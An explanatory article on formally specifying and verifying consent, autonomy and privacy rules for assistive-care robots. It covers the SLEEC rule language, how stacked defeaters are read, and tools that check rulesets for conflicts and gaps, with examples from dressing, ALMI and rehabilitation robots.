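# Formal verification of consent, autonomy and care rules for assistive-care robots

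## What does it mean to verify that a care robot respects consent and autonomy?

Assistive-care robots help people with everyday tasks that age, illness or disability has made difficult, such as dressing, cooking, exercising or getting help after a fall. Formal verification uses mathematical methods to prove that a description of a system has a stated property. In recent years a group of computer scientists, lawyers and ethicists, many of them at the universities of York and Toronto, has applied formal verification to care robots. They write down rules about when a robot needs a person's agreement, or how it should protect their privacy, and then try to prove that the robot's design follows those rules.

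Suppose a robot shares a flat with someone who has mild memory problems and is unsteady on their feet. The robot's camera detects a person lying on the kitchen floor. The robot can contact emergency support and hold a simple spoken exchange, so it asks whether to call, and the user says no.

Better engineering does little to settle whether a robot should call for help when a user who has fallen tells it not to. Even with a perfect fall detector and calls that connect within seconds, a robot whose task is to get help after a fall would succeed by calling, and so override an adult's decision about their own body and home. A robot whose task is to obey the user would succeed by doing nothing, though the user may have a broken hip or be too confused to judge. Someone has to decide beforehand which consideration gives way, for how long and on what evidence, and write that decision precisely enough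 for software to follow.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give a rule for this case. When the robot detects a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes. After that, the robot may call but is not required to. "Assent" means the agreement a user expresses at the time. It is an observable proxy for the abstract principle of autonomy, and it can fall well short of informed consent.

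A rule that a care robot must respect consent or autonomy is a normative requirement, meaning that it requires the system to respect a social, legal or ethical norm, as distinct from performing its task. Researchers call these norms SLEEC, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) treats such requirements as boundaries on what a system may do, and gives the example of a robot that dresses a patient in a room with the curtains open. The robot may put the gown on quickly and gently and still violate the patient's privacy, because closing the curtains is not part of the task of dressing.

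### The three robots

*The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) lists the usual tasks of assistive robots: reminding people to take medication, fetching objects, monitoring safety, and talking someone through an everyday task. Most of the evidence on whether the norms for such robots can be verified comes from three robots, which are at quite different stages of development.

The dressing robot helps a physically impaired person living at home to put on a garment such as a coat or gown. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, chose this task because it is so common, citing a figure of over 80% of people in skilled nursing homes who need daily help with dressing. Their robot also detects falls through a smartwatch and cameras, and then contacts support services.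 It can send audio and video to a remote operator, and it controls the heating, lights and curtains. A catalogue entry for a robot with the same two roles, the University of Toronto's *DressAssist (Assisted-Care Dressing)*, adds a touch screen, software that looks for distress in speech and facial expressions, and some duties as a companion. However, Getir Yaman and colleagues verified a design model, which is a set of diagrams of the control software. They adapted it from a laboratory study by Camilleri, Dogramadzi and Caleb-Solly (2022), *A Study on the Effects of Cognitive Overloading and Distractions*, which measured how distraction changes a person's movements while a robot dresses them and had no consent rules to check.

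ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) is a project that the University of York and the robot maker PAL Robotics began in 2021. It uses PAL's TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm, to support a home user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The robot guides the user through cooking a simple pasta dish, fetches ingredients, and calls emergency support after a fall or a fire alarm. The project team worked out these uses with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The arm can carry only three kilograms, according to the University of Toronto, so the robot can't lift a person off the floor. After a fall, it can help mainly by deciding whether to call for support.

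ALMI is fairly described as a prototype, though sources disagree about how far it got. The University of Toronto's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* lists its stage as deployed, simulation and modelling. The University of York's *Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction (ALMI)* and PAL Robotics' *Project ALMI pilots*, both from the project's developers, call it only a proof of concept. Stefanakos describes trials in simulation and in a home-like setting, and the fall in the project's demonstration video was simulated.

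The third robot is ARI, a humanoid also from PAL Robotics. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, place it in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes who must follow a strict diet and exercise programme. A smartwatch sends the robot each patient's heart rate, activity level and glucose trends. The robot counts repetitions, encourages the patient, gives reminders at mealtimes and alerts a nurse if something goes wrong. The team wrote nine rules for this scenario and tried one of them on a real ARI, again as a proof of concept. Their software watches the robot as it runs and steers it back within the rules, whereas the dressing-robot study looked for a proof about the design in advance.

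### Models, properties and counterexamples

Formal verification proves properties of a model, which is an exact but simplified description of the states a system can be in and how it moves between them. A property is a precise statement that every behaviour of the model has to satisfy. Model checking automatically searches all the behaviours of a finite model for one that breaks the property. If the search finds one, the tool reports it as a counterexample, a sequence of events that shows how the violation occurs.

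A toy robot with two states, Waiting and Calling, is enough to show the idea. Its design allows four steps:

- From Waiting, the user falls and says yes to a call: go to Calling.
- From Waiting, the user falls and says no: stay in Waiting.
- From Waiting, the user falls and gives no answer: go to Calling.
- From Calling, the call ends: go back to Waiting.

Suppose the property is that the robot enters Calling only after the user has said yes. Even if the robot runs for ten years, its history will be a sequence of these four steps, so checking all four covers every possible history. The third step breaks the property. In the counterexample, the user falls and gives no answer, and the robot calls.

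An engineer can quickly fix this by making the third step stay in Waiting. The model checker then proves the property, but this also guarantees that the robot will never summon help for anyone who is unconscious. The engineer assumed that the design was wrong, when the counterexample showed only that the design and the property conflicted.

A tester, by contrast, puts the robot or a simulation of it through a number of falls and watches what happens. If every volunteer answers yes or no, even a thousand trials won't show what the robot does when someone doesn't answer. According to *A Survey of Static Formal Methods for Building Dependable Industrial Automation Systems* (2021), exhaustive testing is very expensive, while formal verification covers a model completely but often works only for small to medium models. Size is a problem because each added reading multiplies the number of combinations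 to check. Ten yes-or-no readings give 1,024 combinations, and a clock or thermometer would multiply that further. Engineers therefore make their models smaller. In the tool that Getir Yaman and colleagues built, a whole-number reading such as temperature needs a finite range. If that range is 0 to 35, the proof doesn't cover a room at 36 degrees.

Within those limits, the technique has a good record. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists full-scale communication protocols, air traffic control systems and wheel brakes among the technique's successes. Testing still has one large advantage, because a tester can use the real robot, with its real microphone, in a room with a real person.

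### Four questions

Calling a robot "verified to respect consent" conflates at least four questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next.

1. Are the rules right?
2. Are the rules consistent with one another?
3. Does the robot's design obey the rules?
4. Does the physical robot obey the rules?

As written, the fall rule forbids the robot to summon help for an unconscious person, who needs it most but cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues point this out and repair the rule so that the ban applies only if the user is responsive. An automatic check can help to find such a gap, but only after somebody has stated that the robot must remain able to summon help for an unresponsive person. People, not an automatic check, have to decide whether four minutes is the right length of time and how much weight a "no" should carry when it comes from someone with dementia,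 and it matters which people decide. For the rehabilitation rules, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academic experts, all working in fields related to computer science. The interviews led to corrections and brought out a disagreement over whether a rule on sharing a patient's data protects autonomy or simply follows the law, but they are weak evidence of what patients or nurses would accept.

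Consistency is a narrower question, and a machine can settle much of it. Suppose a second rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The user falls and refuses a call, and one minute later the alarm sounds. The fire rule now requires a call by the third minute, but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth, so no robot can obey both. This conflict can be found from the text of the rules alone, without a robot design. But showing that rules are consistent is little help in answering the first question, since a rulebook whose only rule is "never call anyone" is also consistent.

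A design-level proof answers the third question. It compares a model of the control software with a rule and shows that the rule allows everything the model can do. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate a failure with an invented ALMI design in which the robot finishes its current task before it responds to an emergency. In the counterexample, the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The user agrees to a call, but the call goes out only after five minutes, when the rule allows four. A test could easily miss this mistake because it shows up only if the user falls at certain moments, which model checking is good at finding. However, the proof takes the rule as given. If the design had satisfied the original rule, it would still have left the unconscious user on the floor.

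A design-level proof leaves the fourth question open because it does not model how the robot senses the user. In the rule language of Getir Yaman and colleagues, a measure is a value that is, by definition, always immediately available to the robot. The user's assent to a support call is one such measure, and in the model it is either true or false. In a real kitchen, that value has to come from a speech recogniser interpreting the mumbled words of a shaken person on the floor, and from somebody's earlier decision about which words count as a yes. If the recogniser mistakes a "no" for a "yes", the robot makes the call against the user's wishes even though its software has obeyed every rule. Other measures require even more inference from sensor data. The dressing robot's rule about opening curtains, for example, depends on how distressed the user is, which a robot might have to estimate from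 heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice.

Existing engineering tools can narrow part of this gap. Engineers can translate a verified design into code automatically, which avoids mistakes a programmer might make by hand. They can also extract the model from finished code instead of from a design diagram, as *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) describes. Both methods tie the proof more closely to the program, but the program still relies on sensor data, which can be wrong. The robot could also check, while it runs, whether the assumptions behind its proof still hold. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* mentions a method of this kind and adds that its worked example was simpler than any real autonomous system.

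## How does respect for autonomy become a rule a machine can read?

A model checker can only check a precise rule, and "respect the user's autonomy" is not precise. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) set out a procedure for turning the principle into a rule. They apply it to a dressing robot and call the result a proof of concept. Calinescu and colleagues present the ALMI rules as an example of what such a procedure produces, and De Sanctis and colleagues followed the procedure for the rehabilitation robot.

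### From a principle to a first rule

The procedure starts with a list of principles. Townsend and colleagues take their core list from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who named seven basic duties: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, avoiding harm, doing good, self-improvement and justice. They don't rank these duties, because they think what matters most depends on the situation. Ross's list doesn't include autonomy, so they take it from medical ethics. They also draw on human-rights law, professional codes, and cultural and religious sources. For the dressing robot, they choose doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and protecting privacy.

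Next, the engineers list what the robot can sense and do. For the dressing robot, the list includes cameras, voice recognition and control of the curtains. The list limits what the rules can be about, since a rule about facial expressions is useless to a robot that can't read them. The search for rules can also add to the list. To get help after a fall, ALMI needed only to detect the fall and place a call, but a further ability, checking whether the user assents, came from ethical frameworks for AI. Calinescu and colleagues move the list to the start in their version of the procedure, because a capability such as a camera helps to determine which principles are at stake.

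No sensor detects autonomy, so each principle needs an observable proxy. Townsend and colleagues give autonomy two proxies: the user's consent or assent, and the user's ability to give the robot instructions. They split avoiding harm into physical and psychological well-being, and privacy into not being seen undressed and control over personal data. The participants then go through the robot's capabilities and ask which proxies each one could support or undermine. Voice recognition supports both proxies for autonomy because the user can give instructions and consent or assent by speaking. A voice-only call to the support team protects the user's health, and also their privacy, because they may be half dressed and won't appear on video.

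Each link between a proxy and a capability can be the basis for a preliminary rule. One of the first rules for the dressing robot is that it should open the curtains when the user tells it to. This rule comes from the link between instructions and voice recognition, and is based only on autonomy.

For ALMI, Calinescu and colleagues also go from autonomy to assent to voice recognition, which gives the measure `humanAssents`. This leaves out much of the principle. Townsend and colleagues define autonomy as a person's effective capacity to make decisions that matter in their own life. Assent covers one decision at one moment, and voice recognition covers only assent that a user speaks aloud. Because `humanAssents` is either true or false, silence, "not yet" and "ring my daughter instead" must each count as a yes or a no. Townsend and colleagues accept losses of this kind, saying that a set of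 rules can give practical substance to some key features of a principle but not claiming that it captures the whole. Whether assent is a fair proxy for autonomy is a question for law and care practice.

### The search for exceptions

The curtain rule has an obvious flaw, since the user may be undressed when they give the instruction. In the later stages of the procedure, people with different expertise look for such flaws by asking how obeying the rule could damage some other principle. They can use tools such as data-protection or human-rights impact assessments. Some of the concerns they find are legal. For example, if the robot uses emotion recognition to detect distress, the law may require it to tell the user that it does.

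To fix the privacy problem, Townsend and colleagues keep the curtain rule and add a defeater, an "unless" clause that cancels or replaces the rule's response. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. They then assess the new version against each principle and find that it improves privacy and explainability but is worse for autonomy and the user's psychological health. Because a refusal could upset the user badly, they add a second defeater, under which the robot opens the curtains for a highly distressed user even if the user is undressed. This improves autonomy and psychological health but reduces privacy.

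Under the finished rule, the robot refuses a user who calmly says that they don't mind being seen, but opens the curtains for a user who makes the same request in great distress. The privacy at stake is the user's own, so a calm and informed instruction arguably ought to count for more than distress. Anyone taking part in the procedure can propose another defeater to address this objection, but a gap stays in the rule until somebody notices it. Townsend and colleagues suggest a further defeater for a user who is undressed at night with the lights off, when opening the curtains would expose nothing.

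When principles conflict, the stakeholders decide which matters more in that context. Townsend and colleagues want the stakeholders to include users, carers, health practitioners, lawyers, ethicists and developers. They don't expect the group to agree every time or to list every defeater, and they think people may have to live with some deep moral conflicts. The participants repeat the process after each change and stop when another round would add no confidence in the rule. The paper doesn't report who helped write the curtain rule, so the rule is better evidence of how the procedure works than of what users of such a robot would want.

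### The SLEEC language

At this point the curtain rule is still in ordinary English, which can be ambiguous. In the original wording, the user "tells" the robot to open the curtains, and the robot "tells" the user why it won't. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* that the first "tells" means "asks" and the second means "says". A program needs a separate term for each meaning, though a human reader hardly notices the difference.

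Getir Yaman and colleagues designed a small formal language called SLEEC, named after the norms it expresses. The first block of a specification declares the events, measures and constants, and the second uses them to state the rules. By convention, event names start with a capital letter, measure names start with a lowercase letter, and constant names are all in capitals.

| Construct | Meaning |
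|---|---|
| `event` | Something that happens at an instant, such as `HumanOnFloor` |
| `measure` | A value the robot can read when needed: true or false, a number, or a point on an ordered scale such as low, medium, high |
| `constant` | A setting, such as a time limit, whose value can wait until someone installs the robot |
| `when … then …` | After the trigger event, the response must follow; `and` can add a condition on measures to the trigger |
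| `within …` | A deadline for the response |
| `otherwise …` | What the robot must do if the deadline passes |
| `not … within …` | A ban on an event for a stated time |
| `unless … then …` | A defeater; if it has no `then` of its own, it just cancels the response |
| `{ … }` | Brackets that show which response a defeater applies to |

A rule applies only after its trigger occurs. If the response has no `within`, the robot can take any amount of time to respond. If it has a deadline but no `otherwise`, the robot breaks the rule by missing the deadline. Adding `otherwise` gives the robot a second way to comply. For example, at mealtime the rehabilitation robot must gently wake a sleeping patient within five minutes, or otherwise alert a nurse.

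In a ban, `within` sets how long the ban lasts. "Call within four minutes" requires one call at some point in the next four minutes, whereas "not call within four minutes" forbids any call during that time. The language requires a time limit on every ban because of how its formal semantics treats triggers. Once triggered, a rule stays in force until its response is complete, and it can't be triggered again before then. A required call is complete when the call is made, but no event completes a ban, so it ends only when its time runs out. Without a time limit, a user who refused help after one fall would stop the robot from ever calling emergency support again, even if they asked for it after a later fall.

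### ALMI's three rules

Calinescu and colleagues print three sample rules for ALMI. The first concerns meals:

```
R1 when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
   unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

Under rule R1, when the user's scheduled mealtime arrives, the robot must tell them within ten minutes. If they are busy with something personal that the robot should not interrupt, it postpones the reminder. R1 sets no limit on the delay, so a robot could wait until bedtime and still obey the rule. The reminder matters most for users with cognitive impairments, who may not remember the meal themselves.

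```
R2 when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes
```

R2 requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. It has no defeater, so the robot must call even if the user says they have only burnt the toast.

R3 is the fall rule, and in it the principle of autonomy finally reaches a form that software can process. The default serves the user's safety:

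```
R3 when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

Autonomy comes in as the defeater, which follows directly in the rule and turns the duty to call into a ban of the same length:

```
   unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

Calinescu and colleagues set the ban at four minutes in the printed rule but describe it as three in their discussion. The rule's condition is "not assents" rather than "refuses", so it treats silence as refusal. The robot would therefore abandon an unconscious user, a fault that a later version fixes.

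The formal semantics of Getir Yaman and colleagues also fixes when the user's answer counts. The measures in a rule's defeaters are read only once, as soon as the trigger occurs and before any time passes. Interpreted strictly, this leaves the robot no time to ask the question. It also means that a user who says no cannot lift the ban by changing their mind a minute later.

### Two readings of stacked defeaters

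The lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists who helped design the SLEEC language strongly preferred "unless" to "if-then-else". They found rules with several defeaters easier to read with "unless". However, two research groups interpret "unless" differently in such rules.

Troquard and colleagues, who translate SLEEC rules into classical logic, follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in reading "A unless B" as "if not B, then A". This reading doesn't specify what happens if B is true. Their example is that Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome, which is compatible with her joining remotely from Rome. Adding "in which case" specifies what happens if B is true, so "A unless B, in which case C" means "if not B, then A, and if B, then C". The SLEEC language gives the same result for a single defeater, whether or not the defeater has its own response.

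When a rule has two defeaters in a row, the English wording doesn't settle whether the second modifies the whole rule or only the first defeater. In the York account, it modifies the whole rule. The formal definition from Getir Yaman and colleagues tests the last defeater first and moves to the one before it only if the last is false. As Calinescu and colleagues put it, the outermost true defeater decides the response. In the worked example, a firefighting drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it flies home, unless the temperature is above 35 degrees. Above 35 degrees, the rule requires no action from the drone, whether or not anyone is nearby.

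Troquard and colleagues put the brackets elsewhere, so that the second defeater sits inside the first. Suppose a rule has the trigger C0 with the response O0, a first defeater C1 with the response O1, and a second defeater C2 with the response O2. Their translation is:

- If C0 is true and C1 is false, do O0.
- If C0 and C1 are true and C2 is false, do O1.
- If C0, C1 and C2 are all true, do O2.

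The first line doesn't mention C2 at all. If the first defeater is false, the robot follows the default whatever the second one says. The two accounts therefore compare as follows once the trigger has occurred:

| First defeater (C1) | Second defeater (C2) | York account | Logical account |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | O0 | O0 |
| true | false | O1 | O1 |
| false | true | **O2** | **O0** |
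| true | true | O2 | O2 |

The two accounts differ only in the third row. In the curtain rule, that row describes a user who is dressed and highly distressed. The robot opens the curtains under both accounts, because of the second defeater in the York account and by default in the logical account. The difference therefore doesn't show in this rule, which Troquard and colleagues use as their running example. In a footnote, they mention the other bracketing as a possible alternative that would allow a similar analysis.

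Their translation is meant to let a robot work out its obligations with standard reasoning software. They ran the curtain rule in two logic-programming systems and got the answers they expected. They also proved that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules imposes a given obligation is coNP-complete, which means the worst cases are hard for any known method. This is unlikely to matter much for care robots, since Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a robot to have tens of rules rather than hundreds. A more serious limit is that the translation can't represent lengths of time, such as R3's four minutes. De Sanctis and colleagues build on the translation for the rehabilitation robot, restoring deadlines and adding the word "after" for a response that must wait.

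The rehabilitation robot also inherits the logical account of defeaters, and there the choice affects patients. Its rule S2 applies during training. If the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. The rule then has three defeaters, in this order:

1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks for their input through a graphical interface.
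3. If they have a physical problem resulting from the exercises, it tells them that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

A patient might complete every repetition but hurt a shoulder while doing so, which makes only the last defeater, the injury, true. On the York account, the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse. On the logical account, the robot stops checking because the first defeater is false, so it misses the injury and shows the next exercise after a minute.

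The prose description of S2's semantics could mislead a reader here, because De Sanctis and colleagues write that the last defeater takes priority over the others. Their program code settles the matter. It reaches the response to a defeater only if that defeater and all the earlier ones are true. With three defeaters there are eight possible combinations, and the two accounts disagree about half of them:

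| Patient | York account | Logical account |
|---|---|---|
| Did all repetitions, no encouragement, physical problem | Suspend session, alert nurse | Show next exercise |
| Did all repetitions after encouragement, physical problem | Suspend session, alert nurse | Show next exercise |
| Did too few repetitions, no encouragement yet, physical problem | Suspend session, alert nurse | Encourage patient |
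| Did all repetitions after encouragement, no physical problem | Ask patient for input | Show next exercise |

De Sanctis and colleagues ordered the defeaters so that the robot checks for a physical problem only after it has tried encouragement. This keeps it from interrupting a session whenever a patient merely lacks motivation. They add that the robot's ordinary task software, not the SLEEC rules, should handle severe physical problems. That is reasonable for a collapse but less convincing for the sore shoulder, which may not be severe enough for the task software to catch. None of the other eight rules mentions an injury from exercise.

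But the York account does worse in the last row of the table, where the patient needed some encouragement, then finished the set and feels fine. The sensible action is plainly to show the next exercise, which happens only under the logical account. S2 needs both kinds of bracketing, because "already encouraged" should matter only for a patient who did too few repetitions, while a physical problem should override everything. The SLEEC language can express this combination with curly brackets, but an author has to know that the bracketing matters, which isn't apparent from the plain sentence with three "unless" clauses.

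### When a user refuses medicine

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) apply the same approach to a refusal that may be dangerous. A care robot reminds its user to take their medicine, and the user refuses. Respect for autonomy favours leaving the user alone, while the duty to prevent harm favours making sure they take it.

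The robot's action is worked out with a decision ladder, a diagram that psychologists and engineers use to break a decision into steps. The left side goes up from a first alert, through gathering information, to a diagnosis. At the top, the decision-maker weighs the options against a goal. The right side goes down through a target state, a list of tasks and a procedure to the action itself. The ladder also has three levels, taken from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's work on human performance. Skilled behaviour at the bottom is automatic, behaviour in the middle follows stored rules, and behaviour at the top involves thinking through the consequences.

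Townsend and colleagues have the robot handle the bottom and middle levels. At these levels, a timer goes off, the robot tells the user about the medicine, and it recognises that the user is refusing. People handle the top level by deciding beforehand which principle should take priority, and the robot carries out their choice. Townsend and colleagues ask these people to choose from behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", as if they didn't know whether they would turn out to be the patient.

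When a user refuses a medicine, the robot can follow four paths, because the right action depends on two facts about the medicine. The first is whether it is critical to the user's health, as insulin is for someone with diabetes and a vitamin tablet usually isn't. Preventing harm takes priority if the medicine is critical, and autonomy does if it is not. The second is urgency, which determines how soon the robot must act on a critical medicine. It must act immediately for an asthma inhaler but can wait a couple of hours for an antibiotic. For a non-critical medicine, the robot counts the refusals and calls for support once they reach a limit, which the paper suggests setting at ten.

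Townsend and colleagues decided that a critical medicine outweighs a refusal without consulting anyone outside the research team, and patients might well decide differently. The case is hypothetical, and the researchers leave interviews with stakeholders to future work. One passage lists health practitioners, carers and patients as the people to interview, but a later one lists doctors, nurses and carers and omits patients, even though the case is about a patient refusing medicine.

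The paper states four rules in English and then combines them into two rules in the SLEEC language. The coded versions don't say quite the same thing:

| Situation | Rule in English | Rule as coded |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, high urgency | Give the medicine and call support immediately | Do so within 1 minute |
| Critical, medium urgency | Stand off for 2 hours, then give the medicine and call support | Do so within 1 minute |
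| Critical, low urgency | Stand off for 2 hours, then give the medicine and call support | Do so within 2 hours |
| Not critical, fewer than 10 refusals | Do not give the medicine; count the refusal | Count the refusal |
| Not critical, 10 refusals | Call support and reset the counter | Call support and reset the counter |

The differences between the English rules and the code all work against the user who says no. The English rule makes the robot wait at least two hours before it tries again to give a refused antibiotic, but the code makes two hours the maximum, so the robot could act at once. The SLEEC language has no single construct for a response that must wait, which De Sanctis and colleagues' "after" provides. The code drops the waiting period for a medicine of medium urgency, because its defeater applies only if urgency is below medium. The code also omits the instruction not to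 give a non-critical medicine, the only case in which autonomy takes full priority. The robot must count the refusal, but it may still give the vitamin tablet. Restoring the ban would require declaring an event for giving the medicine and choosing how long the ban should last.

An automatic check for conflicts between the two coded rules would not catch any of this. The same event triggers both rules, but one applies only if the medicine is critical and the other only if it is not, so they never both apply to the same refusal.

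## How are contradictions and gaps in the rules found?

Unlike the two medicine rules, many rules for a care robot can apply at the same time. An ethicist's rule about falls and a safety engineer's rule about fires may both be sensible, yet require opposite actions when someone is on the floor of a smoky kitchen.

Developers look for contradictions and gaps in the rules before they check any robot against them. No design can obey two rules in a situation where they conflict, and engineers may search the software for a fault that is in the rules. If a rule is missing, a design can pass every check and still harm the user. Checking the rules first also takes little effort, because it needs only their text and no model of the robot. Getir Yaman and colleagues put this step between writing the rules and verifying the design. Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti (2026) teach the same order in their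 tutorial *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering*, which uses a dressing robot as its example.

### Four kinds of problem

Rules conflict when the robot cannot obey all of them. Some rules conflict every time they apply. In an example from Feng and colleagues, one rule requires a dressing robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes if a dressed user asks, and another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request. They call this a vacuous conflict, and a careful reader would probably notice it. A situational conflict arises only in certain circumstances, so it is much easier to miss. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes one in health monitoring, where two rules clash if the user's assessed risk is high and the user asks the system to stop monitoring their vital signs, wants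 privacy, and does not consent to escalation.

A rule is redundant if the other rules already guarantee what it requires. Suppose a dressed user asks for open curtains, and the robot must signal at once that it will open them, then open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A further rule that gives it 30 minutes from the request is redundant. This does no immediate harm, but it can cause trouble later if somebody changes one rule and forgets the others.

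A set of rules is insufficient if a robot can obey all of them and still cause a harm they should prevent. The University of Toronto's full ALMI ruleset, which is much longer than the three sample rules R1 to R3, originally gave the robot five minutes to call the emergency services after a smoke alarm. Its authors also listed failing to call within two minutes as a harm to avoid. A robot that called in the fourth minute would obey the rule and still cause the harm. The authors fixed this by adding a two-minute rule, which made the five-minute rule redundant.

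Rules are over-restrictive if they forbid something the robot needs to be able to do. Feng and colleagues describe a robot that must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. Both rules can look reasonable, and they don't conflict with each other, but together they require the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall. It can therefore never stay with the user for half an hour, even if its developers want it to.

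A tool can find conflicts and redundancy from the rules alone. To find insufficiency and over-restrictiveness, it also needs a list of harms to prevent, which Feng and colleagues call concerns, and a list of things the robot must remain able to do, which they call purposes. Suppose L(R) is the set of all traces that obey the rules R, L(c) is the set of traces in which a concern c occurs, and L(p) is the set of traces that achieve a purpose p. The rules are insufficient for c if L(R) and L(c) share at least one trace, and over-restrictive for p if L(R) and L(p) share no traces.

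### Checking rules in pairs

Getir Yaman and colleagues check the rules two at a time. Their tool translates each rule into tock-CSP, a mathematical language for interacting processes in which an event called "tock" marks one unit of time. FDR, a model checker for this language, then runs two rules side by side and lets an event happen only if both rules allow it. It searches for a deadlock, a state in which nothing more can happen. For example, suppose the deadline for a call required by one rule has arrived, but another rule still forbids the call. Time cannot advance until the robot calls, and the robot is not allowed to call. FDR reports the events that led to the deadlock as a counterexample.

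If the two rules don't conflict, FDR checks whether one makes the other redundant. A rule is redundant if it allows every behaviour that the other rule allows.

Checking the rules in pairs keeps each search small. The full ALMI ruleset has 39 rules and therefore 741 pairs, but the tool can skip any pair that has no events in common.

Some conflicts arise only when three rules are combined, so checking the rules in pairs misses them. Suppose a robot must call the emergency services within two minutes of a fall or, failing that, inform the user's caregiver within the next two minutes. A second rule forbids calling the emergency services for ten minutes if the user doesn't assent, and a third likewise forbids contacting the caregiver for ten minutes. Any two of these rules are compatible, but if the user refuses help, the robot can't obey all three.

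### Checking the whole ruleset at once

LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool that Feng and colleagues built, translates all the rules into first-order logic, which expresses statements about what holds "for every" object and what "exists". The 30-minute curtain rule becomes: for every request at a time t, if the user is dressed at t, there exists an opening of the curtains at some time between t and t + 30. The tool then passes the combined rules to a satisfiability solver. The solver either finds a scenario, made up of events, times and readings, that fits everything in the formula, or proves that no such scenario exists. Each kind of problem needs a different search:

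| Problem | What the solver searches for | Result that reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | A scenario that obeys all the rules and in which a given rule applies | None exists |
| Situational conflict | A history in which a rule comes to apply while other rules block its response | One exists |
| Redundancy | A scenario that breaks a given rule but obeys all the others | None exists |
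| Insufficiency | A scenario that obeys all the rules and includes a listed harm | One exists |
| Over-restrictiveness | A scenario that obeys all the rules and achieves a listed purpose | None exists |

If the solver finds a scenario, LEGOS-SLEEC prints it as a short timeline. If the solver proves that none exists, the tool traces the proof back to the rules and highlights the clauses responsible. A lawyer or nurse can then see which words to change without reading formal logic.

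LEGOS-SLEEC checks all the rules together, so it can find the three-rule conflict over a fall and the redundancy of the curtain rule, which also involves three rules. It can also search for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness, which the pairwise method does not do. It places no upper limit on times or numerical readings, whereas FDR needs a finite range for each number.

However, its search for situational conflicts can miss some, although every conflict it reports follows from the rules. It looks for a rule whose response is impossible from the moment the rule applies, so it can miss a case in which every response still looks possible but a chain of later duties makes a clash unavoidable. FDR follows events forward until the robot is stuck, so it can catch such a chain if two rules are enough to produce it.

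FDR also reports some conflicts that LEGOS-SLEEC would not. In the York semantics, a rule that is waiting for one response blocks the other responses it mentions. Getir Yaman and colleagues give two rules for a firefighting drone whose battery is running out near a person. One sends the drone home and the other makes it sound an alarm. Each rule mentions both actions, so each blocks the action the other requires, and the result is a deadlock. In LEGOS-SLEEC, the drone could do both. The York semantics is harder to justify logically, but it draws attention to two rules that require different actions in the same situation, which the people who wrote them may want to discuss.

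A rule with no time limit means different things in different tools. In the York semantics, the robot can respond at any time, but in LEGOS-SLEEC it must respond at once. Suppose one rule says "call support" after a fall and another says "call support within two minutes". FDR reports the rule with no limit as redundant, while LEGOS-SLEEC reports the two-minute rule. The tools differ more on bans without a time limit. The York language doesn't permit them, but in LEGOS-SLEEC they last only for an instant. The fall rule in Toronto's original ALMI ruleset has no time limit, so a user's refusal would bind the robot only at the moment of the fall.

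The main reason for using tock-CSP is that engineers can also use model checking to compare a robot's design with the same translated rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues say first-order logic would not allow this.

### A fall and a smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues use the pairwise method to find a conflict between two of ALMI's rules. The fire rule, R2, requires a call within two minutes, while the fall rule, R3, forbids one for four minutes if the user does not assent. They write that the rules conflict if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, but the rules as printed lead to a different result.

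If a fall occurs at minute 0 and the alarm sounds at a later minute a, R2 requires the robot to call by minute a + 2, and R3 forbids it from calling until minute 4. If the alarm sounds in the first two minutes, the robot has no permitted time to call, because a + 2 is no more than 4. An alarm at minute 2.5 causes no conflict because the robot can call after the ban ends at minute 4 and before minute 4.5.

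The alarm may also sound before the fall. R2 gives the robot two minutes to call, and during that time the user might fall while hurrying to the stove. If the robot has not called yet and the user does not assent, the four-minute ban covers the rest of the two minutes. The rules can therefore clash if the alarm sounds within two minutes before or after the fall.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. If the robot has not already called, a ban of b minutes causes a clash when a is between −2 and b − 2. That range is −2 to 2 for a four-minute ban and −2 to −1 for a one-minute ban. The shorter ban therefore prevents the clash for every alarm that follows a fall, but not for every alarm that precedes one.

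| Alarm sounds | R2 requires a call by | Four-minute ban | One-minute ban |
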